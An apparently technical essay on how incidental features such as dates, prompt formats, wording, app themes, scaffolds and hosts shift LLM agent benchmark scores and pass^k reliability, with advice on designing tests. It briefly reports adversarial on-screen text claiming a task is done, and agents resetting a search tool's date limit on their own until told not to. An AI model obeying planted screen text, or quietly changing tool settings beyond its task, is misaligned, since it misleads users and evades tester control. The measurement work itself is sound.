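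The large gaps on GSM8K are also weaker evidence than they look. For written answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used each model's usual temperature and fixed the random seed, so the result for any one date is repeatable. But once a new date changes a single word, the same random numbers apply to different text, and the answer can change by chance. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that each run used about 132 problems. A model that always solved 120 of them and solved each of the other 12 half the time would have a gap of about seven points over a year of daily runs, even if no date were harder than another. The first three tests in the table don't have this problem, because the researchers read the model's answer from its probabilities without a random draw.

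Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that helped in general. They looked for a trend over the year, for dates that helped a model on more than one test, and for dates that helped more than one model. The typical correlation was close to zero in each case. When they compared two models on the same test, a date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. If the same holds for agents, Sonnet 4.5's result in 2029 is no reason to expect 2029 to help another model or another set of tasks.

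In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) eliminated random sampling by testing six open models at temperature 0, using 96 questions from each of four benchmarks. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly. They ran each model with a baseline date and eight others chosen at random from 2024 to 2026. Between two of these dates, the answers to a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out.

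Changing the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, and changing the batch size while keeping the date switched 4.2%. Much of the date's effect therefore probably has little to do with time. A new date, like a new batch size, can change an answer when the model's top choices were nearly tied. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed.

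These switches affect reliability more than accuracy. At temperature 0 with a fixed setup, each question is either right or wrong on a given date, so two runs with the same date always agree and pass^2 equals that date's accuracy. If the two runs use different dates, the chance of passing both is lower by half the share of questions that switch, or 3.3 points at the median. A tester who runs every trial on one afternoon therefore measures the same-condition score, while a customer who uses the agent on different days gets something closer to the random-condition score.

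Zahran and colleagues also searched for dates that strongly changed each model's output and added six from 2024 to 2026, for about 15 dates per test, as in the airline experiment. Across the 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst date was 6.2 points. The largest was 24 points, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The airline experiment's 11.6-point gap is large by comparison but not extraordinary, especially since its scores also contain repeat noise. No date from 2024 to 2026 made any model significantly worse than its baseline.

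The researchers used an automated search to find dates outside those years that lowered scores substantially. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU questions by 36.5 points. The two Llama models often refused to answer and questioned the date instead. In one case, Llama 3.2 3B had to discuss a quotation without using commas. Given the date 1 July 1963, it first objected that this was before the birth of the computer, and it failed because the objection contained commas.

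Particular dates did more harm than distant years. With the day kept at 14 July, changing the year to any value from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by at most 5.2 points on either of two benchmarks. The other four models' scores did not drop significantly at any date the search found.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo write less in December?

The best-known claim about dates is that ChatGPT does less work in December because it learned from its training text that people work less at the end of the year. Some users suggested this in December 2023, when there were complaints that ChatGPT had become lazy. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo with one programming task and two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December. In the results Willison quotes, 477 answers per prompt averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December,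 about 5% less (p < 0.0000003).

TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* states that others independently reproduced the result, but CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble doing so. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Databricks, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and might be due to chance.

With a p-value that low, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between those two sets of answers, but Lynch compared only two prompts on one task. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date often changes a model's text. For five of their six models, more than half of answers differed between two ordinary dates. One date from each month can't separate the effect of the month from that of the particular words in the prompt, so a test of December would need several dates in each month and many tasks.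 Lynch also measured length, and a shorter program may work just as well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues covered a whole year with newer models and found no consistent trend in accuracy.

### Why 2024 might have been worst

One explanation for the airline result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included events after May 2024, so its sense of the present conflicts with that stated date. Many customers give a day and month without a year, and an agent that filled in 2025 would search for flights that don't exist. A date in 2029 is later than anything the model learned about, so it might cause less confusion.

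The results for distant dates count against this explanation. A model troubled by being one year out of date should have more trouble with dates in 1924, but scores were lowest on the original dates. *Date Fragments* (2025) also suggests the opposite result. It examined how models split dates into tokens and found that accuracy fell by up to ten points on uncommon historical and future dates, which tended to be split into more tokens. But its questions required reasoning about the dates themselves, which most airline tasks require much less.

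Another possible explanation is that the model saw the airline tasks in training. They have been public since June 2024, so its training data may include them with their original dates. Familiarity would normally help, but the model did worst on the version with those dates. Familiarity could hurt if the model had learned from the faulty answer keys that Princeton lists, but there is no evidence of this in the scores.

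The third possible explanation is the program that moved the dates. It has to change the current time in the policy, every flight and booking in the database, the customers' instructions and the answer key. If it misses any date, the task changes. The program left the example dates in the tool descriptions unchanged, so an agent whose task was set in 2029 still saw examples from 2024. This would be more likely to confuse the agent than to help it, so it can't easily explain why the agent did better on every shifted version.

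Moving the dates may have made some flights impossible to book, which could explain the change in score. Tasks that require a booking would then become harder. But many airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request that the policy forbids, such as SASY's example of a customer who gives a difficult personal reason for changing a basic-economy ticket. If the search finds no available flights, an agent that would have given in can't make the forbidden change, so it passes. The effect on the overall score therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

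The scores of the 14 shifted versions could help distinguish these explanations. If the cause is a fault in the shifting program or a memory of the original tasks, the original's score would differ from those of the shifted versions, which would all be about the same. If the cause is a sense of the present, scores would change with distance from the model's own time. If the date acts as noise, as in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, scores should vary with no pattern by date. A fault in the shifted data is the easiest explanation to check, and testers should rule it out before concluding that the model does better with certain years.

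### Dates the tester doesn't control

A tester who fixes the date in a benchmark may not control the date the model receives. Many open models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges messages into the form the model expects, and some templates insert today's date. Companies that run models may also add the date on their own servers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Alibaba's Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The model gave the correct date, although its template doesn't include one.

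They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on each day of one week in December 2025, letting OpenAI supply the date. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to four points, a difference of about eight correct answers out of 198 questions. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score. With only one week of data, the effect of the date can't be separated from the effect of anything else OpenAI changed from day to day.

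The date OpenAI inserts into a prompt can contradict the one in the test. In February 2026, a developer reported this on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026, then asked them for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the date they were told. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, saying that OpenAI's system message had priority over the developer's instruction. Each model answered only once, but the conflict would affect any benchmark that sets its own date. An OpenAI model running the airline tasks in 2029 might have two current dates in its prompt, three years apart.

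Readers can rarely check published results for this. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None stated the date, though 13 named the type of processor.

A search tool can also have a date setting, which limits results to pages from before that date. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, had agents use such a tool to fill in missing words in the abstracts of scientific papers. They scored each result by its similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. In one set of tests on papers from 2015, GPT-3.5's average score ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 depending on the cut-off, while GPT-4o's stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The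 cut-off isn't an incidental feature, because it changes what the agent can find out. A tester who changes the date in the prompt but doesn't limit the search tool to match has therefore changed the task, because the agent can read about events after the prompt's date. The agents in this study also tended to reset the search date themselves until the researchers told them not to.

### What a rerun would need

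Before a rerun tests any model, a script should carry out the actions in the answer key for each task and each set of dates, and confirm that the flights are available and the final database is correct. This would catch missing flights and most dates that the shifting program overlooked. The example dates in the tool descriptions also need to be moved, and any faulty tasks that remain from Princeton's list need repair. Barres, one of the benchmark's designers, lists a March 2026 release, τ³-Bench, that includes corrections contributed by users.

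The most informative new version would shift the dates by one week, which changes nearly every date in the text but keeps the year and the days of the week the same. If scores rise as much as they did for 2029, the year isn't the cause. Moving the dates to 2029 also changes the weekdays, which could matter if a customer mentions one. For example, 15 May is a Wednesday in 2024 and a Tuesday in 2029. A shift of 28 years would keep the weekdays the same for dates between 1901 and 2099.

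To test for familiarity, someone would have to write new airline tasks that no model has seen and run them with both 2024 and 2029 dates. If scores improve with 2029 dates only on the published tasks, the likely reason is the model's memory of those tasks. If the cause is instead the model's sense of the present, the best year should depend on when its training ended, so the rerun should include older and newer models.

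The trials for all versions should run in random order over the same period, so that a temporary server problem affects every version equally. The tester should also record the complete prompt, including any date that the provider discloses adding. If repeat noise is near the maximum calculated above, the tester would need about 19 trials per task for each version to detect a five-point difference in pass@1 between two versions with 80% power. Testing five versions would take 4,750 trials, about a quarter more than the original experiment used for 15 versions.

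## Changes of formatting, wording and interface

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt formatting, such as capital letters and punctuation. Each prompt in their tests has several labeled fields, such as a passage and an answer. The label can be "Passage" or "PASSAGE", followed by a colon or a dash, and the next field can start after a space or on a new line. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates the possible combinations of these choices, and treated the resulting formats as equivalent because they all contain the same information.

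Testing every format on every question would take too many model runs, so the program FormatSpread samples formats and searches for the best and worst of them. It tries each one on a few questions, then uses most of its remaining runs on formats that could still prove to be the highest or lowest. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included more worked examples.

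These figures measure pass@1 on questions that need a single answer, and they don't subtract the variation between repeated runs. The spread also grows as more formats are searched, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. How well a format suited one model was only weakly related to how well it suited another, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found the same for dates. Comparing two models in one arbitrary format can therefore favour either by chance.

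### How much came from the scoring

A model can lose points for giving the right answer in an unexpected form. Many tests look for the answer with a fixed pattern, and if the pattern requires "Answer: B", a model that writes "The correct option is B" gets no credit. Other tests skip the written answer and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may not be the one it would have written. A new prompt format can change the result of either method even if the model would solve the question equally well.

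Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics and questions about stories. They scored most answers with both these mechanical methods and a language model judge, and concluded that part of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Their study compares accuracy and model rankings across prompts, so it concerns pass@1 and does not estimate pass^k.

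An LLM judge adds its own noise to the scores. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for a particular application, reports that a judge at temperature 0 changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. Agent benchmarks that check a database avoid much of this problem, because the wording of the agent's confirmation doesn't change the database. But τ-bench also checks the agent's messages for required facts, so an agent could still fail by stating a fact in an unexpected form.

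### What newer models show

A study has to compare the variation between wordings with the variation between repeats of the same wording to show that wording matters. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) takes this distinction from psychological testing, where test-retest reliability is agreement between repeats of one questionnaire and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that should measure the same thing.

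In one recent test, wording made no clear difference to scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that four widely used testing programs each word the prompts for GPQA-Diamond's science questions differently, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores (pass@1) between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

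*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Rewording the questions did not make the answers vary more than repeating an identical prompt did. The reworded questions produced more similar answers for one model and no clear difference for the other. But the study did not grade the answers for correctness, and two answers can be very similar in meaning and still differ in the one number that decides whether a task passes.

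Wording can matter more when there is no single right answer. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent alien creatures, and three other models judge how far each creature departs from familiar life on a scale from 0 to 10. Rewording the request changed a model's score by a median of 1.21 points and only partly preserved the models' ranking. That figure is not corrected for the variation between repeated runs with the same wording.

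### Princeton's tests of reworded requests and renamed fields

An agent reads many tool results as well as the user's request, and a change of format in any of them can affect it. Few studies have measured how such changes affect pass^k. In the computer-use study that altered the wallpaper, icons and time zone, pass^3 fell by 0.2 to 5.5 points.

Princeton's tests cover more models but measure average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Princeton's reliability tracker, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The agents attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, calculations and reading files. Each agent ran every task five times under the original conditions, at temperature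 0 where the model allowed it.

GPT-4o then wrote five new versions of each request. For the main results, these imitate hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. On τ-bench, the simulated customer was also told to keep the new style for the rest of the conversation.

The environment tests changed how the tools present information. Rabanser and colleagues give reordered fields, new date formats and renamed parameters as examples of changes that an agent should tolerate. The table shows the changes they made to one flight record and one tool in the airline tasks.

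| Feature | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Field name | flight_number | flightNumber |
| Departure time | 14:00:00 | 2:00 PM |
| Booking status | confirmed | CONFIRMED |
| Structure | The record alone | The record inside a "success" message |
| Parameter of a tool | reservation_id | reservationId |

The software translated the new parameter names back before running each tool, so the database worked as before. On GAIA, the changes included writing dates out in words, adding "please" and "thank you" to questions, and putting search results in a different layout.

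Rabanser and colleagues scored an agent's robustness separately for reworded requests, changed environments and simulated tool failures. For each, they divided the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its original accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% gets 0.90.

Most models had ratios close to 1 for changed environments and tool failures, but those for reworded requests varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the request was reworded, while several models lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few valid tool calls however the customer phrases it, whereas a reworded GAIA question can start the agent on a different search. The newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones.

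Rewording may also have changed some of the tasks. The protocol tells GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and removes very short versions, but two of its published examples show that a task can still change. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

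The other example closely resembles Mia Li's booking. The original mentions three checked bags, but one new version replaces this with "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent that takes them for hand luggage would record no checked bags and fail. The main results don't use this version's more conversational style, but a similar rewording error could lower an agent's score in any style. The risk is especially high in GAIA, which requires an almost exact match with the correct answer. If a new version omits the requested answer format, an agent could find the right answer and still fail.

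The ratios for tool failures may be high because agents rarely see the faults, rather than because they are robust. The test triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing program then automatically retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls.

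### What a ratio of average accuracies hides

Suppose an agent always passes 20 of the 26 airline tasks and never passes the other six. With a new wording, it never passes five of the 20 and always passes five of the six. Its accuracy is 77% with either wording, so the ratio is 1, even though the results on ten tasks have reversed. A user who keeps one wording gets a pass^5 of 77%. If each attempt uses one of the two wordings at random, pass^5 is only 59%, because the agent then passes each of those ten tasks half the time.

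Capping the ratio at 1 also hides sensitivity to changes that improve performance. The airline agent did better with 2029 dates than with the original ones, so its ratio would be 1, a perfect score.

A ratio slightly below 1 can mean a large loss of reliability. If a new wording multiplies every task's success rate by 0.95, it multiplies pass^8 by 0.95^8, or about 0.66. If the loss instead falls on tasks that the agent rarely passed anyway, pass^8 drops much less, even though the ratio of average success rates is the same.

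Rabanser and colleagues did not subtract repeat noise, and because the ratio is capped, that noise always makes an unaffected agent look slightly fragile. If an agent passes each of the 26 tasks 80% of the time and the wording has no effect, five trials per task under each condition would give an average ratio of about 0.975, and about one test in five would give less than 0.95. For an agent with 80% accuracy, noise is greatest when all tasks are equally hard, as here, so the bias is smaller if some tasks are easy and others hard.

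Repeating the whole comparison would show how large this noise is. *Beyond Leaderboards* cites a benchmark in which the gap between two settings varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points across identical reruns and by 32.7 points in the worst case.

### The same task in different versions of an app

The look of an app can also affect agents that work through the screen. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content can be changed through a settings file. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. They ran more than 10,000 trials in total.

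In the most quoted result, the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% across the eight versions. This range excludes tasks the agent failed in every version. Over all 15 tasks, its success rate ranged from 2% to 29%. The table includes all the tasks and separates changes of appearance from changes of content, with the default version in both groups.

| Agent | Pass@1 across four visual styles | Pass@1 across five kinds of content |
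|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% to 84% | 78% to 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% to 77% | 75% to 82% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5% to 43% | 19% to 42% |
| Kimi-VL | 12% to 29% | 2% to 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3% to 8% | 2% to 23% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1% to 4% | 0% to 2% |

The visual styles, which are clearly incidental features, were the default, a dark theme, black and white, and a font resembling handwriting. The content versions were the default, a German translation, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is already complete. The last two add an obstacle, so they test something closer to resistance to deception.

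UI-TARS, which works only from an image of the screen, was the agent most clearly affected by appearance. Its success rate was 41% in the default style and 5% with the dark theme, where it also got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often. The effect depended on the screen's resolution. In a separate test, switching from the default style to the dark theme lowered the success rate from 69% to 6% at 1920 × 1080 pixels, but only from 63% to 61% at 1280 × 720.

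The ranges for the two strongest agents are weaker evidence. Across the eight versions, GPT-4o's scores differ by up to six points and Claude's by up to 13. If the version made no difference and each task had five trials per version, random variation between trials would still put the best and worst scores about eight points apart for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude. These estimates are based on how much each agent's results varied in the default version.

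Ullrich and colleagues compared the standard deviation for trials within a single version with that for trials from all the versions together. The combined figure was consistently larger, and for Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS it was more than twice as large. They concluded that testing on one fixed version understates how much an agent's success will vary.

The conclusion is sound for UI-TARS and Kimi-VL, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The standard deviation across all versions includes the noise between repeats of the same version, which Ullrich and colleagues did not subtract. A standard deviation based on few trials also tends to be too low. If a task has a success rate of 0.9 in every version, the standard deviation averages 0.22 for eight trials of one version but 0.30 for all 64 trials from eight versions.

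OpenApps reports pass@1, but its results for single tasks show how pass^k would vary with the version of the app. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in 93% of trials with the default version. It always succeeded in three other versions, never succeeded in three more, and succeeded 20% of the time in the last. A tester who used only the default version would estimate a pass^3 of about 80%. The expected pass^3 is just under 48% for a user who keeps one randomly chosen version, and would be about 14% if the version changed at random between trials.

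Averages over tasks also hide some of these changes. Qwen2.5-VL's overall success rate rose from 8% to 23% with misleading descriptions, but about six of those 15 percentage points came from one task, opening a named page, where its success rate rose from 6% to 100%. With the same descriptions, it opened irrelevant apps in 36% of cases, up from 3%.

### Requiring success across repeats and variants

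A test could also combine repeats and small changes in one score by requiring a model to be right on every try at a question and its close variants. For example, a model might answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on all five tries when some of the tries reword the question.

The single-try figure is a pass@1. The stricter one resembles pass^k, except that the attempts include different versions of the question, so it combines the effect of the variants with repeat noise. If every question had a 97% success rate, five independent tries at the same wording would all succeed 86% of the time, so a fall of this size doesn't by itself show that the variants caused any errors. If the errors were concentrated on a few hard questions, repeats alone would lower the score less, and the variants would have to account for more of the fall. Comparing the result with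 the same number of tries at the original wording would show how much of the fall comes from repeats alone.

### Design choices that move scores

Some of the largest differences between test results come from features that developers choose, such as the scaffold. The scaffold stays with the agent in real use, so it is part of what the test measures. A user's dark theme is incidental because the developer doesn't control it and the task is the same without it.

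A setting can belong to either group, depending on who controls it. A company that writes its own prompt can test several layouts and keep the best, which makes the layout a design choice. If customers' software formats the requests, the company has to accept every layout. The agent's operator usually chooses the screen resolution, so someone running UI-TARS could set it to 1280 × 720 pixels and avoid most of the agent's problems with dark themes.

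Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These differences are in the ordinary success rate and include noise between repeated runs. They are large compared with the gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs on the same benchmark.

The programming interface used to reach the model can matter as much. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a gain of 23 percentage points on τ-bench from using its own interface instead of Chat Completions, the standard one that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Rabanser and colleagues used Chat Completions for OpenAI's models, which may have lowered those models' accuracy. The robustness ratios would be less affected if accuracy fell equally in both conditions.

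The same open model can also score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each, and found differences for every model. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones. Others rejected requests when too many arrived, and Epoch counted these rejections as failures if they persisted after retries. One host never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The choice of host is part of a test's design, but these problems are faults, and a tester who doesn't read the error logs could mistake them for the model's own mistakes.

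In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of five agent settings. They ran each combination five times on each of four tasks to separate the effects of the settings from variation between repeated runs. The settings were the information in the prompt, whether the agent reasons in writing, how strongly the prompt asks it to check its answer, the time limit, and the size of the model. The agents had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images or to predict how RNA molecules fold.

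On three of the tasks, the specialised model outperforms the agent's own language model, and the agent's score was the share of that gap it closed. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same combination of settings, and the other 46% was between different combinations. The table shows each setting's effect, which is the difference between the average scores at its best and worst levels, divided by the standard deviation of repeated runs.

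| Setting | Classifying DNA | Galaxy redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Size of the model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Written reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to check the answer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The amount of information in the prompt mattered most on all three tasks. At the lowest level, the prompt didn't mention the specialised model, and at the highest it gave a complete recipe. A recipe makes the task easier, so this is a much larger change than a new layout or a synonym. The instruction to check the answer had no clear effect, since chance alone would produce a value of about 0.1 with this many runs. The ranking of these factors may differ for other models. With Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information.

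These scores are neither pass@1 nor pass^k, but Wiedmann and colleagues also report outcome consistency, which was lowest for the galaxy task, at 0.73. They did not score runs that ended without an answer, which excludes 38% of the attempts at RNA folding. The agents were therefore less dependable than the variation in the scores suggests.

Evaluation settings can change a verdict even when the agent's work stays the same. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, replayed 1,100 recorded steps by agents answering questions from medical papers. A language model estimated how strongly the record supported the right answer before and after each step, so a rise meant the step had helped. This evaluator saw only the record in one setup, and in the other also saw text that a model had written from the same record.

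The two setups disagreed about the direction of the change in 48.3% of comparisons, while repeats of the same setup disagreed in only 0.3%. The repeats reused the same added text, so the 0.3% excludes variation from writing the text again. Zhang and Li measured support for an answer, not whether the agent completed its task, but some developers use such step scores to train agents. Developers using these two setups would often reward a step under one and penalise it under the other.

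## Designing a test that includes incidental variation

A tester can deliberately vary the dates, layouts and wordings in a test so that the score covers the variation an agent will meet in use. The tester first states how the agent will be used and what quantity the test should estimate, then lists the incidental features, decides how to treat each one, checks the altered tasks and divides up the trials. Analysis and reporting come last, but the tester should settle the rules for both before the first trial.

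Suppose an airline plans to run a booking agent all year. The airline has 40 test tasks and a budget for 400 trials. Its developers control the prompt and the model version, but the date changes every day and each customer writes differently.

### Stating the use and the quantity

The airline first has to choose among the same-condition, random-condition and balanced scores. Its customers' requests arrive on many dates, so the random-condition score fits best.

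The test's designers also have to decide whether the score describes only its 40 tasks or tasks like them in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction. The choice also applies to dates. If an accounting agent is tested on five month-end closings, those may be the only dates it ever faces, whereas five dates in an airline test represent a whole year.

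*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this distinction to every part of a test. It counts tasks and prompt wordings as samples from a larger set, but not the model or the temperature, because testers choose those deliberately and seldom want an average over all possible models.

### Fixing, randomising or crossing each feature

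The list of features should include the test setup itself. Mustahsan and colleagues name interface settings, retry rules, timeouts and outside environments as sources of variation between trials. For each feature, the tester can fix one setting, pick a random setting for each trial, or run every task under every setting.

| Feature | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, scaffold, prompt layout | Fix | The airline controls them and will keep them the same |
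| Customer's wording | Randomise | It varies in use, and the airline doesn't need the effect of each wording |
| Order and time of the trials | Randomise | A slow server should not affect one date more than another |
| Date in the task | Cross, with five dates | The airline wants to know whether the date matters |

Fixing a feature at one setting gives the most precise score for that setting but no information about any other. Randomising covers many features without extra trials, but when several change at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure, so the tester should record every setting for every trial.

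The best-known evidence for randomising comes from model training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) examines five training tasks, including image classification, where results depend on arbitrary choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The ideal method searches for good training settings before every run, and 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and reusing the settings took 21 hours, about 51 times less.

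That saving came from reusing the search, and randomising everything else made the method more accurate without extra compute. When only the initial weights varied, 100 runs that reused the search were at best as precise as two ideal runs. When everything except the search varied, they were as precise as two to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

Randomising helps because runs that share an arbitrary choice also share its luck. If single runs have variance V and an average correlation of ρ, the average of n runs has variance

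V/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, ten runs are only as precise as about five independent ones, and adding more runs can't bring the variance below 0.1 × V. This formula applies to both agent trials and training runs.

Crossing is the only treatment that gives a score for each setting on each task, but each added feature multiplies the number of trials. Five dates, three layouts and four wordings make 60 conditions, so running 40 tasks once in each takes 2,400 trials. A full grid can also show that one feature's effect depends on another. Wiedmann and colleagues found that a longer time limit helped more runs finish for all three model sizes, but raised the average score only for the largest model and lowered it for the other two. A test that varied the time limit with only one model would have missed this difference.

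### Checking that a variant is still the same task

A faulty variant can make an agent look sensitive to incidental changes when it isn't. Messing tested three models on multiple-choice questions with four prompt wordings, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because variants have to keep the same task, content, answer format and scoring.

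The first check is that every variant can still be solved. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents that call tools, runs each task's reference solution and keeps the task only if that solution produces the expected result. The airline should repeat this check after each change of date.

The grader and the reference answer must also match the variant. A simple test is to give the grader the correct final database, which must pass, and one with the booking on the old date, which must fail. Some changes don't need a new answer. *ToolRobustBench* keeps the expected result when only the request changes, but may alter it when a tool returns a fault.

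To find text that the program missed, the tester can search everything the agent or grader reads for the old years, months and weekdays. This includes tool descriptions, which still contained 2024 examples in the airline experiment. Shifting the dates back and comparing the files with the originals is a weaker check, because a date that the program misses in both directions will still match the original.

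Running the program with a shift of zero days provides a control. The dates stay the same, so if scores change by more than they normally vary between repeated runs, the program has altered something else.

A change can also be too strong to count as incidental. Rabanser and colleagues define three strengths for their changes to tools. The mildest only renames fields, while the most severe shortens "basic_economy" to "Y" and adds irrelevant text. An agent that has never been told what "Y" means could reasonably misread it, so a failure there may reflect missing information.

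### Dividing 400 trials among dates

The airline could run each of its 40 tasks ten times at one date, or twice at each of five dates. Both plans use 400 trials, but they estimate different things.

| Quantity | Ten trials at one date | Two trials at each of five dates |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 at a particular date | 400 trials, for that date only | 80 trials for each date |
| Pass^k with the date held fixed | k up to 10, for that date only | k up to 2, for each date or averaged |
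| Pass^k with a random date for each trial | No | k up to 5 if the dates are a random sample of many, up to 2 if they are the only ones |
| Pass^k with every date equally often | No | k of 5 or 10 |
| Effect of the date | No | Yes |

For pass@1 on these 40 tasks over the whole year, the variance of the estimate is

D/d + I/(40d) + R/400

where d is the number of dates tested. D is the variance from dates that raise or lower all tasks together, I is the variance from dates that affect each task separately, and R is the average repeat variance of one trial. Suppose the standard deviations behind D and I are 2 and 10 percentage points, and R is 0.12. The standard error is then 3.1 points with one date and 2.1 with five.

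If the airline cared about only one date, running ten trials on that date would be the better plan. The standard error for that date would be 1.7 points, compared with 3.9 points from the other plan's 80 trials on it.

One trial at each of ten dates would lower the standard error for the whole year slightly further, to 1.9 points. But *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a design with one run per condition can't measure the noise between repeated runs. At least two trials per date are needed to separate that noise from the effect of the date on a task.

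Messing recommends a small pilot to find where the variance lies before deciding whether to spend a larger budget on more tasks, conditions or repeats. In the multiple-choice test, most of the variance was between questions, so the best plan was to add questions until they ran out and then add wordings. Asking each question three times with one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget.

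New tasks also cost money to write and check. For the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a trial, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Both sets of advice apply to the mean score, not pass^k.

Tasks can get different numbers of trials. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more trials to noisier tasks, which reduced the variance of the mean score by 13% to 34% on average, depending on the budget. A tester who wants pass^k should use the pilot to set n, the number of trials for each task, and then calculate the score from new trials, so that n is fixed in advance.

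### Separating repeat noise from the effect of the date

Comparing pairs of trials within each task can reveal differences between dates as well as between sessions. Two trials at the same date disagree only because of repeat noise. If the success rate at that date is p, the chance of one pass and one failure is 2p(1 − p). If the date matters, two trials at different dates disagree more often, by twice the variance of the task's success rate across dates.

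The 40 tasks give 200 pairs of trials with the same date and 1,600 pairs with different dates. Suppose one trial passes and the other fails in 48 of the same-date pairs (24.0%) and 417 of the different-date pairs (26.1%). Half the difference between these rates, about 0.010, is the estimated variance of a task's success rate across dates. Its square root gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

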